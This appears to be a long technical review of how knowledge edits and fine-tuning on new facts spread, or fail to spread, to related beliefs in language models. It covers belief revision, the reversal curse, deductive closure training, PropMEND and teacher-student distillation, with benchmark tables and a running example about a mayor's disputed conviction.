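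The second premise is that the right conclusion depends on what one already believed. Suppose someone wants to know whether all ravens are black, has seen only black ones, and has one object in the world left to inspect. If that object is a green apple, they can conclude that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the same apple is almost worthless as evidence. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. To judge an edited model, one would need to know its background beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had considered them.

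An editing method also usually receives only the prompt and the new answer, with no source for the claim. A person who heard that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so, and would sometimes be right to reject the claim.

The makers of a benchmark therefore have to choose one of many possible revised worlds. Asking human annotators doesn't remove the difficulty. If half of them said a newly discovered vertebrate had a 10% chance of being venomous and the other half said 90%, the average would be 50%, which none of them believes.

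### How far belief in the resignation should fall

The mayor's case shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that, by the model's own estimates, a mayor in Vell's position resigns with probability 0.9 if a court convicts her and 0.1 if not. Write C for the conviction and R for the resignation:

P(R) = 0.9 × P(C) + 0.1 × (1 − P(C))

Before the correction, P(C), the probability that the conviction was real, is 1, and the probability of a resignation is 0.9. Afterwards P(C) is 0, and the probability of a resignation should fall to 0.1. If the correction instead leaves P(C) at 0.05, the probability of a resignation should fall to 0.14.

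This holds if the conviction was the only reason to think she resigned. But the training text may also have contained a newspaper report of the resignation. Suppose such a report is 20 times as likely to appear if she resigned as if she didn't, whether or not a court convicted her. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds. Before the correction, the report raises the odds that she resigned from 9:1 to 180:1, a probability of 0.99. After the correction, it raises them from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 0.69.

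The correction may also make the report of the resignation weaker evidence. If the same article announced the conviction, it was wrong about the conviction, so its claim about the resignation deserves less trust. With a likelihood ratio of only 2, the odds after the correction are 2 to 9.

| Support for the resignation apart from the conviction | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
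| None | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A separate report, likelihood ratio 20 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| The same report, once the false conviction has discredited it (ratio 2) | 0.99 | 0.18 |

How far a correction should carry over depends on why the model held the belief. If a model still answers "she probably resigned" after the edit, the edit may have changed only the targeted fact, or the model may be correctly weighing a separate report. A benchmark that expects "she stayed in office" would mark the answer wrong in either case. A developer with access to the training text could search it for such a report. Asking the model for its source is less useful, since it may invent one.

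Logicians can record this difference. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief revision, distinguishes belief sets, which include every logical consequence of what someone believes, from belief bases, which are easier to compute with. A base lists only the beliefs that a person holds independently of their other beliefs. Removing the conviction from a base therefore also removes any belief that rested on it alone, but a language model's weights contain no such list.

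### A world with an exact answer

Hase and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown sources by generating all the training text themselves. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, covering ten relations, and made some relations depend on others, such as occupation on place of study and citizenship on place of birth. From these facts they generated 204 million tokens of short formal sentences, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". They deliberately added noise by stating each fact in ten sentences, of which at least six named the main object and the rest could name another. Other sentences used "and", "or" and "not", or called a statement true or false. A transformer with 83 million weights, trained from scratch on this text, memorised more than 90% of the facts.

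Their ideal reasoner is a statistical model that counts sentences in the same text. It uses the formula from the mayor's case, with schools in place of verdicts. To find the probability that someone is an architect, it averages the share of architects among the people from each school, weighting each school by the probability that this person went there. It treats a new fact as extra observations, just enough to raise the fact's probability to at least 0.95.

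The researchers then edited the transformer with a rank-one change to its feed-forward layers, much like ROME's, and compared it with the ideal reasoner on 5,000 test cases. In one case, they changed the school of Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University. The ideal reasoner's most likely occupation for her changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited transformer gave the new school a high probability but did not make the same change to her occupation. It also did not rate the statement about her new school as true when asked whether it was.

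The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the ideal reasoner's. The two right-hand columns cover only the edits that changed the ideal reasoner's answer about the related fact.

| Question | All edits: before | All edits: after | Related answer should change: before | Related answer should change: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| A related fact about the same person | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
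| The same relation for someone else | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Another relation for someone else | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

The editing did almost no damage to other people's facts, but it also changed almost none of the related inferences. The 1% figure depends on the ideal reasoner's answers, which serve as the answer key. The corpus contained ten sentences that stated Coates's occupation directly. The ideal reasoner uses them only to estimate what people from her school do, not as separate evidence about her. This is correct in the invented world, where only the school affects occupation, and it corresponds to the first row of the mayor's table. Someone who read the corpus without knowing that rule could reasonably treat the ten sentences as a separate report about her and change their mind less often.

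The transformer may also never have learned the rule. Since the text gave each person's occupation outright, it could memorise occupations one by one. It also had trouble with logic before any edit. The probability it gave to a fact differed by 0.40 on average from the probability it gave to the statement that the fact is true, and this difference rose to 0.52 after editing. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. They did not test the transformer with the new fact in its prompt, which would have helped to show whether the method or the model caused the failure.

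In one part of the experiment, the edits corrected facts that the transformer had learned wrongly. They fixed all of these errors, and the related answers agreed with the ideal reasoner 97% of the time. This is not evidence that the corrections carried over, because the related answers had all been right before the edits. It does suggest that a model can store a wrong fact quite separately from related facts, as Huang and colleagues suspected of the errors they corrected in Llama2-7B.

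### When the edit does settle the answer

The objection about many possible worlds does not apply to strict entailments. If Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is his sibling, whatever else is true and however the model learned its other facts. The same goes for Vell's prison term. A separate report of it would be a reason to doubt the correction, but anyone who accepts the correction has to reject the report. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this distinction, and contrast their own probable consequences with the certain ones in RippleEdits and MQuAKE. The objection therefore does not undermine the low scores on sibling questions, but it does apply to a test that expects Leonardo DiCaprio to speak Arabic after an edit makes him Syrian.

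*DeltaLogic* (2026) describes a benchmark that takes existing logic exercises, changes one premise, and checks whether the model revises every conclusion that must change and keeps the rest. Because the benchmark uses strict entailment, the answer key is exact, but the exercises cover only single revisions and have little to do with a model's knowledge of real people.

When a consequence is only likely, a developer who knows whether it holds can settle the question by describing the changed world more fully, as Slocum and colleagues did. But ambiguity can't fully explain poor propagation. Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit the same descriptions, with each clause rewritten as a separate edit, and it still failed on indirect consequences, such as a commercial bakery's safety rules after a change to the usual baking temperature.

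### Whether a model has beliefs to revise

This comparison assumes that a model has something like beliefs, and Hase and colleagues doubt that it always does. A model trained on the writing of countless people may imitate whichever author suits the context, so an edit might change only one of the speakers it imitates. Or a model may be more like a database, whose contradictions are the responsibility of the people who maintain it. Even if a model has beliefs, it isn't clear why a few steps of training on one sentence should make it revise them rationally. Pretraining text is static, and neither it nor later training on human ratings requires a model to fit new information to old. Hase and colleagues mention a 2024 finding as one sign to the contrary: during fine-tuning, models sometimes rely more on sources that have proved more informative.

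In a companion paper, *Are language models rational?*, four of the same five researchers (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) hold that an internal state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. The states of a model trained purely to predict text don't meet this condition, because a state that misrepresents the world may still predict text well. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can give a model the aim of representing the world correctly, and such a model ought to be consistent. An edit is made from outside, so the Bayesian rule for responding to evidence doesn't apply to it, but the model is still required to be consistent afterwards. By this account, a chatbot that denies Vell's conviction but still states her prison term is at fault, whatever caused the denial.

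By the same criterion, the transformer in the Wikidata experiment probably had no beliefs, because it learned only to predict noisy text. That makes it an odd subject for this comparison. But its lack of beliefs matters little to a developer who wants correct answers, whether or not wrong answers are the model's fault.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure a model's credence in a statement. The method is to ask the model whether the statement is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, and divide by the total for agreeing and disagreeing. If the model answers "yes" with probability 0.3 and "no" with probability 0.1, and otherwise neither agrees nor disagrees, its credence is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A consistent model's credence in the statement's negation would be 0.25.

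Edited models handle negation badly. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports a test of this that Qin and colleagues did not run. The edited models tended to answer Y whether the edit had the form "X is Y" or "X is not Y", and whether the prompt read "X is" or "X is not". One of the edits changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Because the models tended to give the same answer to a statement and its negation, the edits hardly count as revisions of belief.

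The evidence of beliefs is better in unedited models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then checked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the rest. For the most capable models, it ranked 80 to 95% of pairs of answers in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much poorer for weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B. Most editing experiments use models of about that size, so they may have looked for revised beliefs in the models that the idea of belief fits worst.

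A model with stable beliefs may still revise them poorly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models followed Bayes' rule more closely when the prompt contained new evidence. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models that answered without reasoning first did not update accurately, even where a simple formula gave the answer, and this held across model families and release years. An edited model that falls short of the ideal reasoner may therefore do no worse than the unedited model with the evidence in its prompt.

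None of these studies of belief changed a model's weights, but Smolin and Wilder's method would work for testing an edit. One could ask a capable model the 16 questions about Vell's resignation before and after the correction. If a single number still predicted the answers, and that number had fallen, the edit would have changed something that the model uses across tasks. How far the number should fall would still depend on whether there was a newspaper report.

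## Fine-tuning on sentences about invented people

The transformer that Hase and colleagues built stored each person's school and occupation but may never have linked the two. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on a correct statement and a few rewordings may learn the fact without linking it to related ones. To test this, researchers fine-tune models on sentences about invented people who appear nowhere else, so any right answer about them must come from those sentences or from luck.

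### What one sentence teaches

Consider the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", about a composer who does not exist. Training a model on it reduces the loss

L = −Σ log P(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the sentence. A token adds less to the loss the more probable the model makes it. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers L.

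The title comes after the name, so the model becomes more likely to produce "Abyssal Melodies" after "Uriah Hawthorne". Nothing comes before the name, so the model only becomes more likely to begin a text with it. The model's answer to "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?" depends on the probability of the name given the title, which does not appear in L.

The effect appears in a model with a four-word vocabulary, made up of two names (Hawthorne and Barrington) and two works (Melodies and Journey). The weights form a table of scores with one column for each word the model reads and one row for each word it might produce next. All the scores start at 0, so every next word has a probability of 25%. One training step on "Hawthorne → Melodies", with a step size of 1, adds 0.75 to the score for Melodies in the Hawthorne column and subtracts 0.25 from the other three scores there. The probability of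 Melodies after Hawthorne rises to 48%, and further steps bring it close to 100%. The Melodies column never changes because the model reads only Hawthorne during training, so the probability of Hawthorne after Melodies stays at 25%.

In a real network, all words share the same weights, so a training update also changes other answers, but nothing directs those changes towards the reverse fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) suggest that training stores information about the work in the representation of the person, but not the other way round. They call the update "myopic" because it doesn't account for the possibility that the model will later have to predict the person from the work. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer, training on forward facts alone leaves the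 weights that would hold the reverse facts at zero.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues tested this on fictitious celebrities. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions, paired them at random, and made three groups of 30 people. In one group, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the second, the description came first. The third group's facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 rewordings in each order used. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes and asked about the first two groups in new wordings. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

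| Order in the training sentences | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% figure is partly due to the scoring method, because answers had to match exactly and a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether models had learned something about the reverse fact, even if not enough to answer correctly. They compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set, in three runs for each of four model sizes, and found no significant difference. In 11 of the 12 runs, the right name was on average slightly less probable. Changing the training settings, adding more data and writing the facts as questions and answers did not help either. But when the prompt contained the fact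 in one order, GPT-4 could easily state it in the other.

They also tested GPT-4, without further training, on the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named the right parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked it to name each parent's child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son.

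This second result is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which orders GPT-4's training text contained. The model may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. To address this, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama models without such training, which were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Text about Tom Cruise's mother usually starts with Tom Cruise, so the pattern is consistent with the first experiment.

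### Invented biographies: comparing, classifying and searching

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested three uses of a fact beyond recalling a sentence or its reverse. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the employer's city, and trained small transformers on them from scratch. Even simple recall depended on varied text. With one biography per person, the models correctly answered 9.7% of direct questions about people who had not appeared in their practice questions. With five differently worded biographies per person, and the sentences in random order, they correctly answered over 96%.

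Allen-Zhu and Li then took models that had learned the facts almost perfectly and fine-tuned them on questions that used those facts about up to 50,000 people. They tested the models on the other 50,000. Some questions were about birth months. Others used a "luckiness" score that the researchers had assigned to each of 100 subjects, so the models also had to learn a ranking. In one version the model answered immediately, and in the other it first wrote the relevant facts, as in "October; September. No."

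| Question | Guessing | Answer at once | Facts written out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was she born in a later month than another person? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Did she study a luckier subject than another person? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier was her subject? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Reaching 95.3% took far more training than sorting twelve months into odd and even should need. Training on questions about 10,000 people gave a score of 75.9%. Training on examples with the facts written out did little for a model that then had to answer immediately. Some models could give a full birth date but not the year alone, because they had learned to produce the year only after the month and day.

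When the biographies began with the name, the models could hardly ever identify a person from a description, even if the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. They succeeded only if some attributes came before the name in the training text. The result was the same with models 5.5 times larger and 50 times as much data. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot serve as databases. That is fair for facts a model has read in only one order, but text about well-known people states many facts in both orders.

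### The same facts in the prompt

GPT-4 could reverse a fact given in its prompt, which suggested that models can reverse facts in the prompt but not facts in their weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same training set either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. For each description of a fictitious celebrity, the model had to choose between four names. It was nearly always right with the facts in the prompt. After fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, even though guessing would be right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model favored names it had learned to produce at the end of other training sentences, whatever the question.

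The gap was narrower in a richer dataset. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories, based on real animals and objects but named with nonsense words, and described it in 2,200 short articles. Here fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. One likely reason is that other facts gave the model an indirect way to reach the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" could reach "eagles are a type of bird" by association, if not by logic. Prompting still did better overall, but it helped little with categories that had only one fact in the training text. Marta Vell's case may be closer to those categories than to the eagles, since the training text contains so little about her.

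Prompting also has limits. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model became much worse at using the facts in the prompt. A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did worse with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

### Models that reason before they answer

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether the long chains of thought that more recent models write close the gap. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train it to search its memory in a chain of thought before answering. On questions that combine two trained facts, the model did about as well as one with the whole training set in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of invented facts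 that the reinforcement learning had not covered.

The fine-tuned model without reasoning still failed at reversals on the fictitious celebrities, even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model did better, but much worse than when the facts were in the prompt. In one successful answer, it was asked who was the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It recalled one name after another (an architect, a hoverboard racer, a crime writer) and rejected each because the description didn't match. Each check went from name to description, the direction the model had learned. This method fails if the model never recalls the right name or misremembers a description. The researchers had made failing to recall the name less likely by also training the model to produce names from the dataset at random.

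### Training and editing in both directions

Another approach is to change how the model trains. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of each sentence and trained models to restore them from the rest. On the fictitious celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right, and 86.4% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions. Both models scored 0% when the name was never hidden during training, so they needed practice at predicting the person from the description, as the loss formula implies.

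Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse. The two patterns were far apart, and a simple classifier could not tell the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between that fact and certain others. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries in memory. If so, a developer who corrects one may leave the other unchanged, even in a model that previously answered correctly in both directions.

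*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced a test set called BAKE and found that most editing methods also did badly in the reverse direction. Stating the fact in the prompt helped somewhat. A later approach fitted the edit from both sides. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that diffusion language models can fail on reversals too, although their ability to fill in hidden words in any order ought to make reversals easier. The paper's method computes keys from both ends of a statement and installs both, so the developer still supplies each direction.

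*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports an exception. Some models trained from scratch on artificial networks of relations developed a regular internal structure for those relations. In these models, editing one fact also changed its reverse and other dependent facts, whereas edits to models without the structure did not carry over. Whether an edit spreads may therefore depend on how the model learned the original facts as well as on the editing method. A model trained on ordinary web text may not have such a structure for facts about mayors' convictions.

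### When models combine facts without help

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) is the best evidence against a general inability to draw inferences from fine-tuned facts. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between cities it knew and places with labels such as "City 50337". No training sentence identified the places. Without any written reasoning, the model still answered that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France and what people ate there. It made mistakes, but consistently beat a baseline that measured how often it gave the same answers for other places. Putting up to 200 of the same facts in the prompt, again without reasoning, barely helped.

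This reverses the result of Lampinen and colleagues, probably because the tasks differ. A model can easily turn around a fact stated outright in its prompt, but it has difficulty working out a location from a list of approximate distances in one pass. Training also used far more material, about 5,000 statements for each place. Every statement contained the label, so the model could reduce its loss on all of them by linking the label to what it already knew about Paris. The test questions also contained the label, so they were in the direction training had favoured. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the reversal curse.

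Another condition is that the model should have learned one of the facts in its original training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on two invented facts could not combine them without writing out their reasoning. When fine-tuning supplied only the first fact and the models already knew the second, a real one, they did clearly better than chance. They recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. This result is encouraging for corrections, which add one fact to many old ones. But the new fact was always the first step in the chain, and a correction about a person is often the second, as in a question about the mayor of Orrin.

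GPT-4o has also had modest success in the reverse direction, from behaviour to name. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained it on the names of fictitious chatbots and descriptions of their behaviour, but on no examples of their replies. For at least one of the chatbots, the model could give the correct name when shown typical replies.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) divides the facts a model already has into "active" facts, which help it infer new ones, and "inert" facts, which it can only recall. Facts were more likely to be active if a simple linear readout could recover them from the model's activity before fine-tuning. Whether the readout could recover a fact predicted generalisation better than whether the model could recall it.

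The same ability can produce errors. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) argues, with a proof for a one-layer model, that fine-tuned models link facts to implications because the two occurred together in training, whether or not one causes the other. If acquitted people in the training text had often resigned, a model that learned of Vell's acquittal might infer that Vell resigned as readily as it infers that Vell has no prison sentence.

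### Training on the correct sentence about Marta Vell

If the developer fine-tunes the model on "Marta Vell has no criminal conviction" in thirty wordings, it should mostly answer correctly when questions start from her name and ask about her record. Questions about the length of her prison sentence are harder because the model has to use the new fact, not just repeat it. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that it will do this much more reliably if it first writes that she has no conviction. Even this may be optimistic, because the invented people had no earlier record to compete with what the models learned about them, whereas Vell's model has already learned that her sentence was eighteen months.

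A question such as "Which mayor went to prison for taking bribes in 2021?" gives the description and asks for the name. If the model learned the false claim from text that put the description before her name, the correct sentence does not weaken the link from description to name. If the model made up the claim when asked about her, that link may not exist, and the model may name her only by chance.

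For some errors, the developer can add the reverse sentence to the training data. If the model names the wrong discoverer of 14 Irene, the developer can add the true sentence "The discoverer of 14 Irene is John Russell Hind." A denial cannot be reversed this way, because "no criminal conviction" describes most people and does not identify Vell. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that swapping the two ends of a statement does not always give a valid inverse. The developer needs the model to stop producing Vell's name after the description of a convicted mayor, and no true sentence about her alone trains that directly.

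Adding sentences that end with her name, such as "The mayor of Orrin, who has no criminal record, is Marta Vell", could make matters worse. After fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the question. If Vell's model did the same, it might name her more often when someone asks for corrupt mayors. None of these studies tested this on a correction, but a developer could, by requesting lists of convicted mayors before and after training. A model that reasons before answering has some protection, because it can check each name on its draft list against what it has learned about that person. This check goes from name to fact, as the correct sentence did in training. An application that asks for only the list, to save time or money, loses that protection.

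## Training a model to draw the consequences of a new fact

A developer who fine-tunes a model on a correct sentence about Marta Vell could also write out the consequences by hand, for instance that Vell never went to prison. The developer would have to do this for every correction and would probably miss some consequences. Several methods try to automate this. Some train the new fact and its consequences into the weights, while others supply the new fact along with the question and teach the model to reason from it.

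### Deductive closure training

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. A model can often work out these consequences when the statements are in its prompt. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, therefore had the model write the consequences itself and then trained it on them. There are three steps:

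1. The model reads a starting statement and writes others that follow from it or contradict it.
2. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Software then finds the most probable way of labelling them all true or false without breaking any of the implications or contradictions.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to "Marta Vell was convicted of bribery", 30% to "Vell has a criminal record" and 70% to "No court has ever convicted Vell". If the first statement is true, the second must be true and the third false, and this labelling has a combined probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054. If the first is false, the most probable labelling makes the second false and the third true, with a combined probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196. The procedure therefore labels the conviction false, although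 the model assigned it a probability of 60%.

This version could remove a false claim without outside information if the model's other answers contradict it. For Vell, it might just as easily confirm the claim, since the model also answers that she went to prison. A developer who supplies a correction fixes its label as true, and the second step only discards statements that conflict with it.

Akyürek and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with counterfactual edits from MQuAKE, the benchmark of multi-step questions. In one variant, the model first recalled related facts, then combined them with the new one. The table shows the percentage of multi-step questions the model answered correctly.

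| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits alone | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo (edits in a separate store) | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Closure training, direct implications | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Closure training, with related facts added | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

The first column is imprecise because ten edits give only 30 questions per run, and the standard errors for closure training were nearly seven points. At 1,000 edits, the lead over MeLLo is only four points. Conflicts between MQuAKE's cases may account for part of the decline.

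The method also helped with reversed facts, though unevenly. After fine-tuning on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, the model correctly named the parent's child 2.2% of the time, and closure training raised this to 48.3%. On two sets of people paired with descriptions, it raised accuracy on reversed questions only from 3.7% to 10.7% and from 3.0% to 15.7%. The prompt was for implications in general and did not mention reversals. A model probably generates "Karen Lawrence's child is Jennifer Lawrence" more readily than it reverses a long description.

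Akyürek and colleagues generated only one layer of implications, so the training text left out the implications of those implications. When they edited facts, they trained only on true statements, which doesn't directly discourage a false one such as "Marta Vell spent eighteen months in prison". In a separate fact-checking experiment, they turned statements labelled false into exercises with "False" as the right answer. A developer could do the same with the false claim about prison.

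### PropMEND: learning how to change the weights

Closure training generates new text and fine-tunes the model for every batch of facts. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) instead trains a second network once, and that network, called a hypernetwork, then turns any new fact into a suitable change to the model's weights. PropMEND extends MEND, whose hypernetwork learned to make an edit hold when the same question is reworded. PropMEND trains the hypernetwork to make an edit carry over to the consequences of the new fact.

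Each round of training works as follows:

1. The software takes a new fact written as ordinary text, f, and computes the gradient of the usual training loss, −log p(f). Applying this gradient unchanged would be ordinary fine-tuning.
2. The hypernetwork transforms the gradient, and the software uses the result to update a copy of the language model.
3. The updated copy answers questions that depend on f. If f is that Keir Starmer became prime minister, one question asks in what year the British prime minister was born.
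4. The software adjusts the hypernetwork so that its next update would produce better answers. The language model itself returns to its original weights.

The quantity to be minimised in the fourth step is

L = −(c/P) Σ log p′(aᵢ | qᵢ) + KL(p(· | x) ‖ p′(· | x))

Here p is the original model, p′ is the updated copy, aᵢ is the right answer to qᵢ, one of P questions, and x is an unrelated question. KL measures how much the two models' predictions for x differ, so this term penalises side effects. The constant c, typically 0.1, sets the balance between the two aims.

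For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is one column multiplied by one row, the same form as ROME's update. PropMEND's hypernetwork receives the column and the row and returns new ones. ROME calculates its pair for one name in one layer, whereas PropMEND produces a pair for every token of the sentence, in up to half of the model's layers. Once trained, the hypernetwork needs only the text of the new fact, and an edit takes a second or two. The edit changes the weights, so the developer doesn't have to supply the fact again.

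Liu and colleagues first used RippleEdits, with 3,686 edits for training and 500 others for testing, on a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights. In about a third of the test questions, the answer appears in the edit itself, so they scored those questions separately. After the Prince edit, for instance, a model can correctly name the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records just by repeating the new name, Nicholas Carminowe. The right-hand column covers questions whose answers the edit should not change.

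| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear in the edit | Answer should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |

Fine-tuning scored very well in the first column but worse than no edit in the second, so a single average would have hidden its failure. In the second column, PropMEND more than doubled the unedited score and matched the prompt's score. That score is still low, partly because a model this small often lacks the other fact needed to answer the question, and Liu and colleagues, unlike Cohen and colleagues, kept those questions in.

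PropMEND's score in the right-hand column rose by almost eight points, even though learning that Prince has another sibling can't help a model name his mother. The hypernetwork must have given the model something besides the new fact, perhaps common answers in the dataset or a better ability to handle its type of question. This could also explain part of the 13-point gain in the middle column.

### What happens with unfamiliar relations

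To test whether the skill transfers, Liu and colleagues built a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit. Each new fact is a short story about an invented person or company linked to three well-known real entities. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The questions ask for the currency of his birth country, or the capital of the country where he spent most of his adult life. The dataset uses 38 relations and 189 real entities, including countries, languages, species, events and creative works.

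The language model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, which correctly answered 91% of the simpler questions, such as what the currency of the United States is. Liu and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 4,000 stories, then tested it on new ones. Some of the new stories used real entities and relations that had appeared in training. In others, the real entities, the relations or both had not.

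| Method | Both familiar | New things | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| New fact in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, larger version | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |

When the relations and things are familiar, PropMEND does as well as putting the new fact in the prompt, even though the invented people are always new. When both are unfamiliar, it gains about nine points over the unedited model, while prompting gains 43. In that case it still does slightly better than the other weight-editing methods.

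A shortage of training doesn't explain the drop. The larger version uses 30,000 stories instead of 4,000 and a hypernetwork with 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model it edits. It became almost perfect on familiar material but did no better when both were new. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller variant on rewordings instead of consequences, its score on familiar material fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. The training objective works, but mostly for the kinds of consequences it covers.

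Every question in this dataset uses the new fact as the first step in a chain of reasoning, which is easier than using it in a later step. The people are invented, so the model has no earlier facts about them to overwrite, and Liu and colleagues tested one edit at a time. In preliminary tests, PropMEND tended to make longer answers worse, so it isn't ready for a chatbot that writes biographies.

### Training on background stories

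*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* trains the model directly on using each new fact. Another model, Gemini 3, writes a short story around the fact, such as one about Robert Sterling becoming chief executive of McDonald's. The model being edited then lists facts it already has about the subject and combines them with the new one in questions like "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A filter removes any question that the model could answer without the new fact.

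Training uses two copies of the model: a teacher that has the story in its prompt, and a student that mostly sees only the question. Training adjusts a small set of weights added to the student to move its predictions towards the teacher's. The finished student answers without the story, so the knowledge is in the weights.

The researchers edited Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which are much larger than the models in most editing experiments. They used three datasets: FictBio, counterfactual cases from MQuAKE, and ReCoE. FictBio contains realistic changes, such as new officials and chief executives, but the people in the new posts are invented. ReCoE has questions that require comparing, counting, sorting or subtracting. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on multi-step questions from FictBio and MQuAKE, with and without a chain of thought.

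| Method | FictBio, immediate answer | FictBio, chain of thought | MQuAKE, immediate answer | MQuAKE, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.3% | 3.6% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions | 86.5% | 83.5% | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| Teacher and student, direct questions | 88.7% | 92.0% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Teacher and student, multi-step questions | 93.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% | 43.6% |
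| The same, with the teacher's reasoning in the training data | not tested | 89.8% | not tested | 83.0% |

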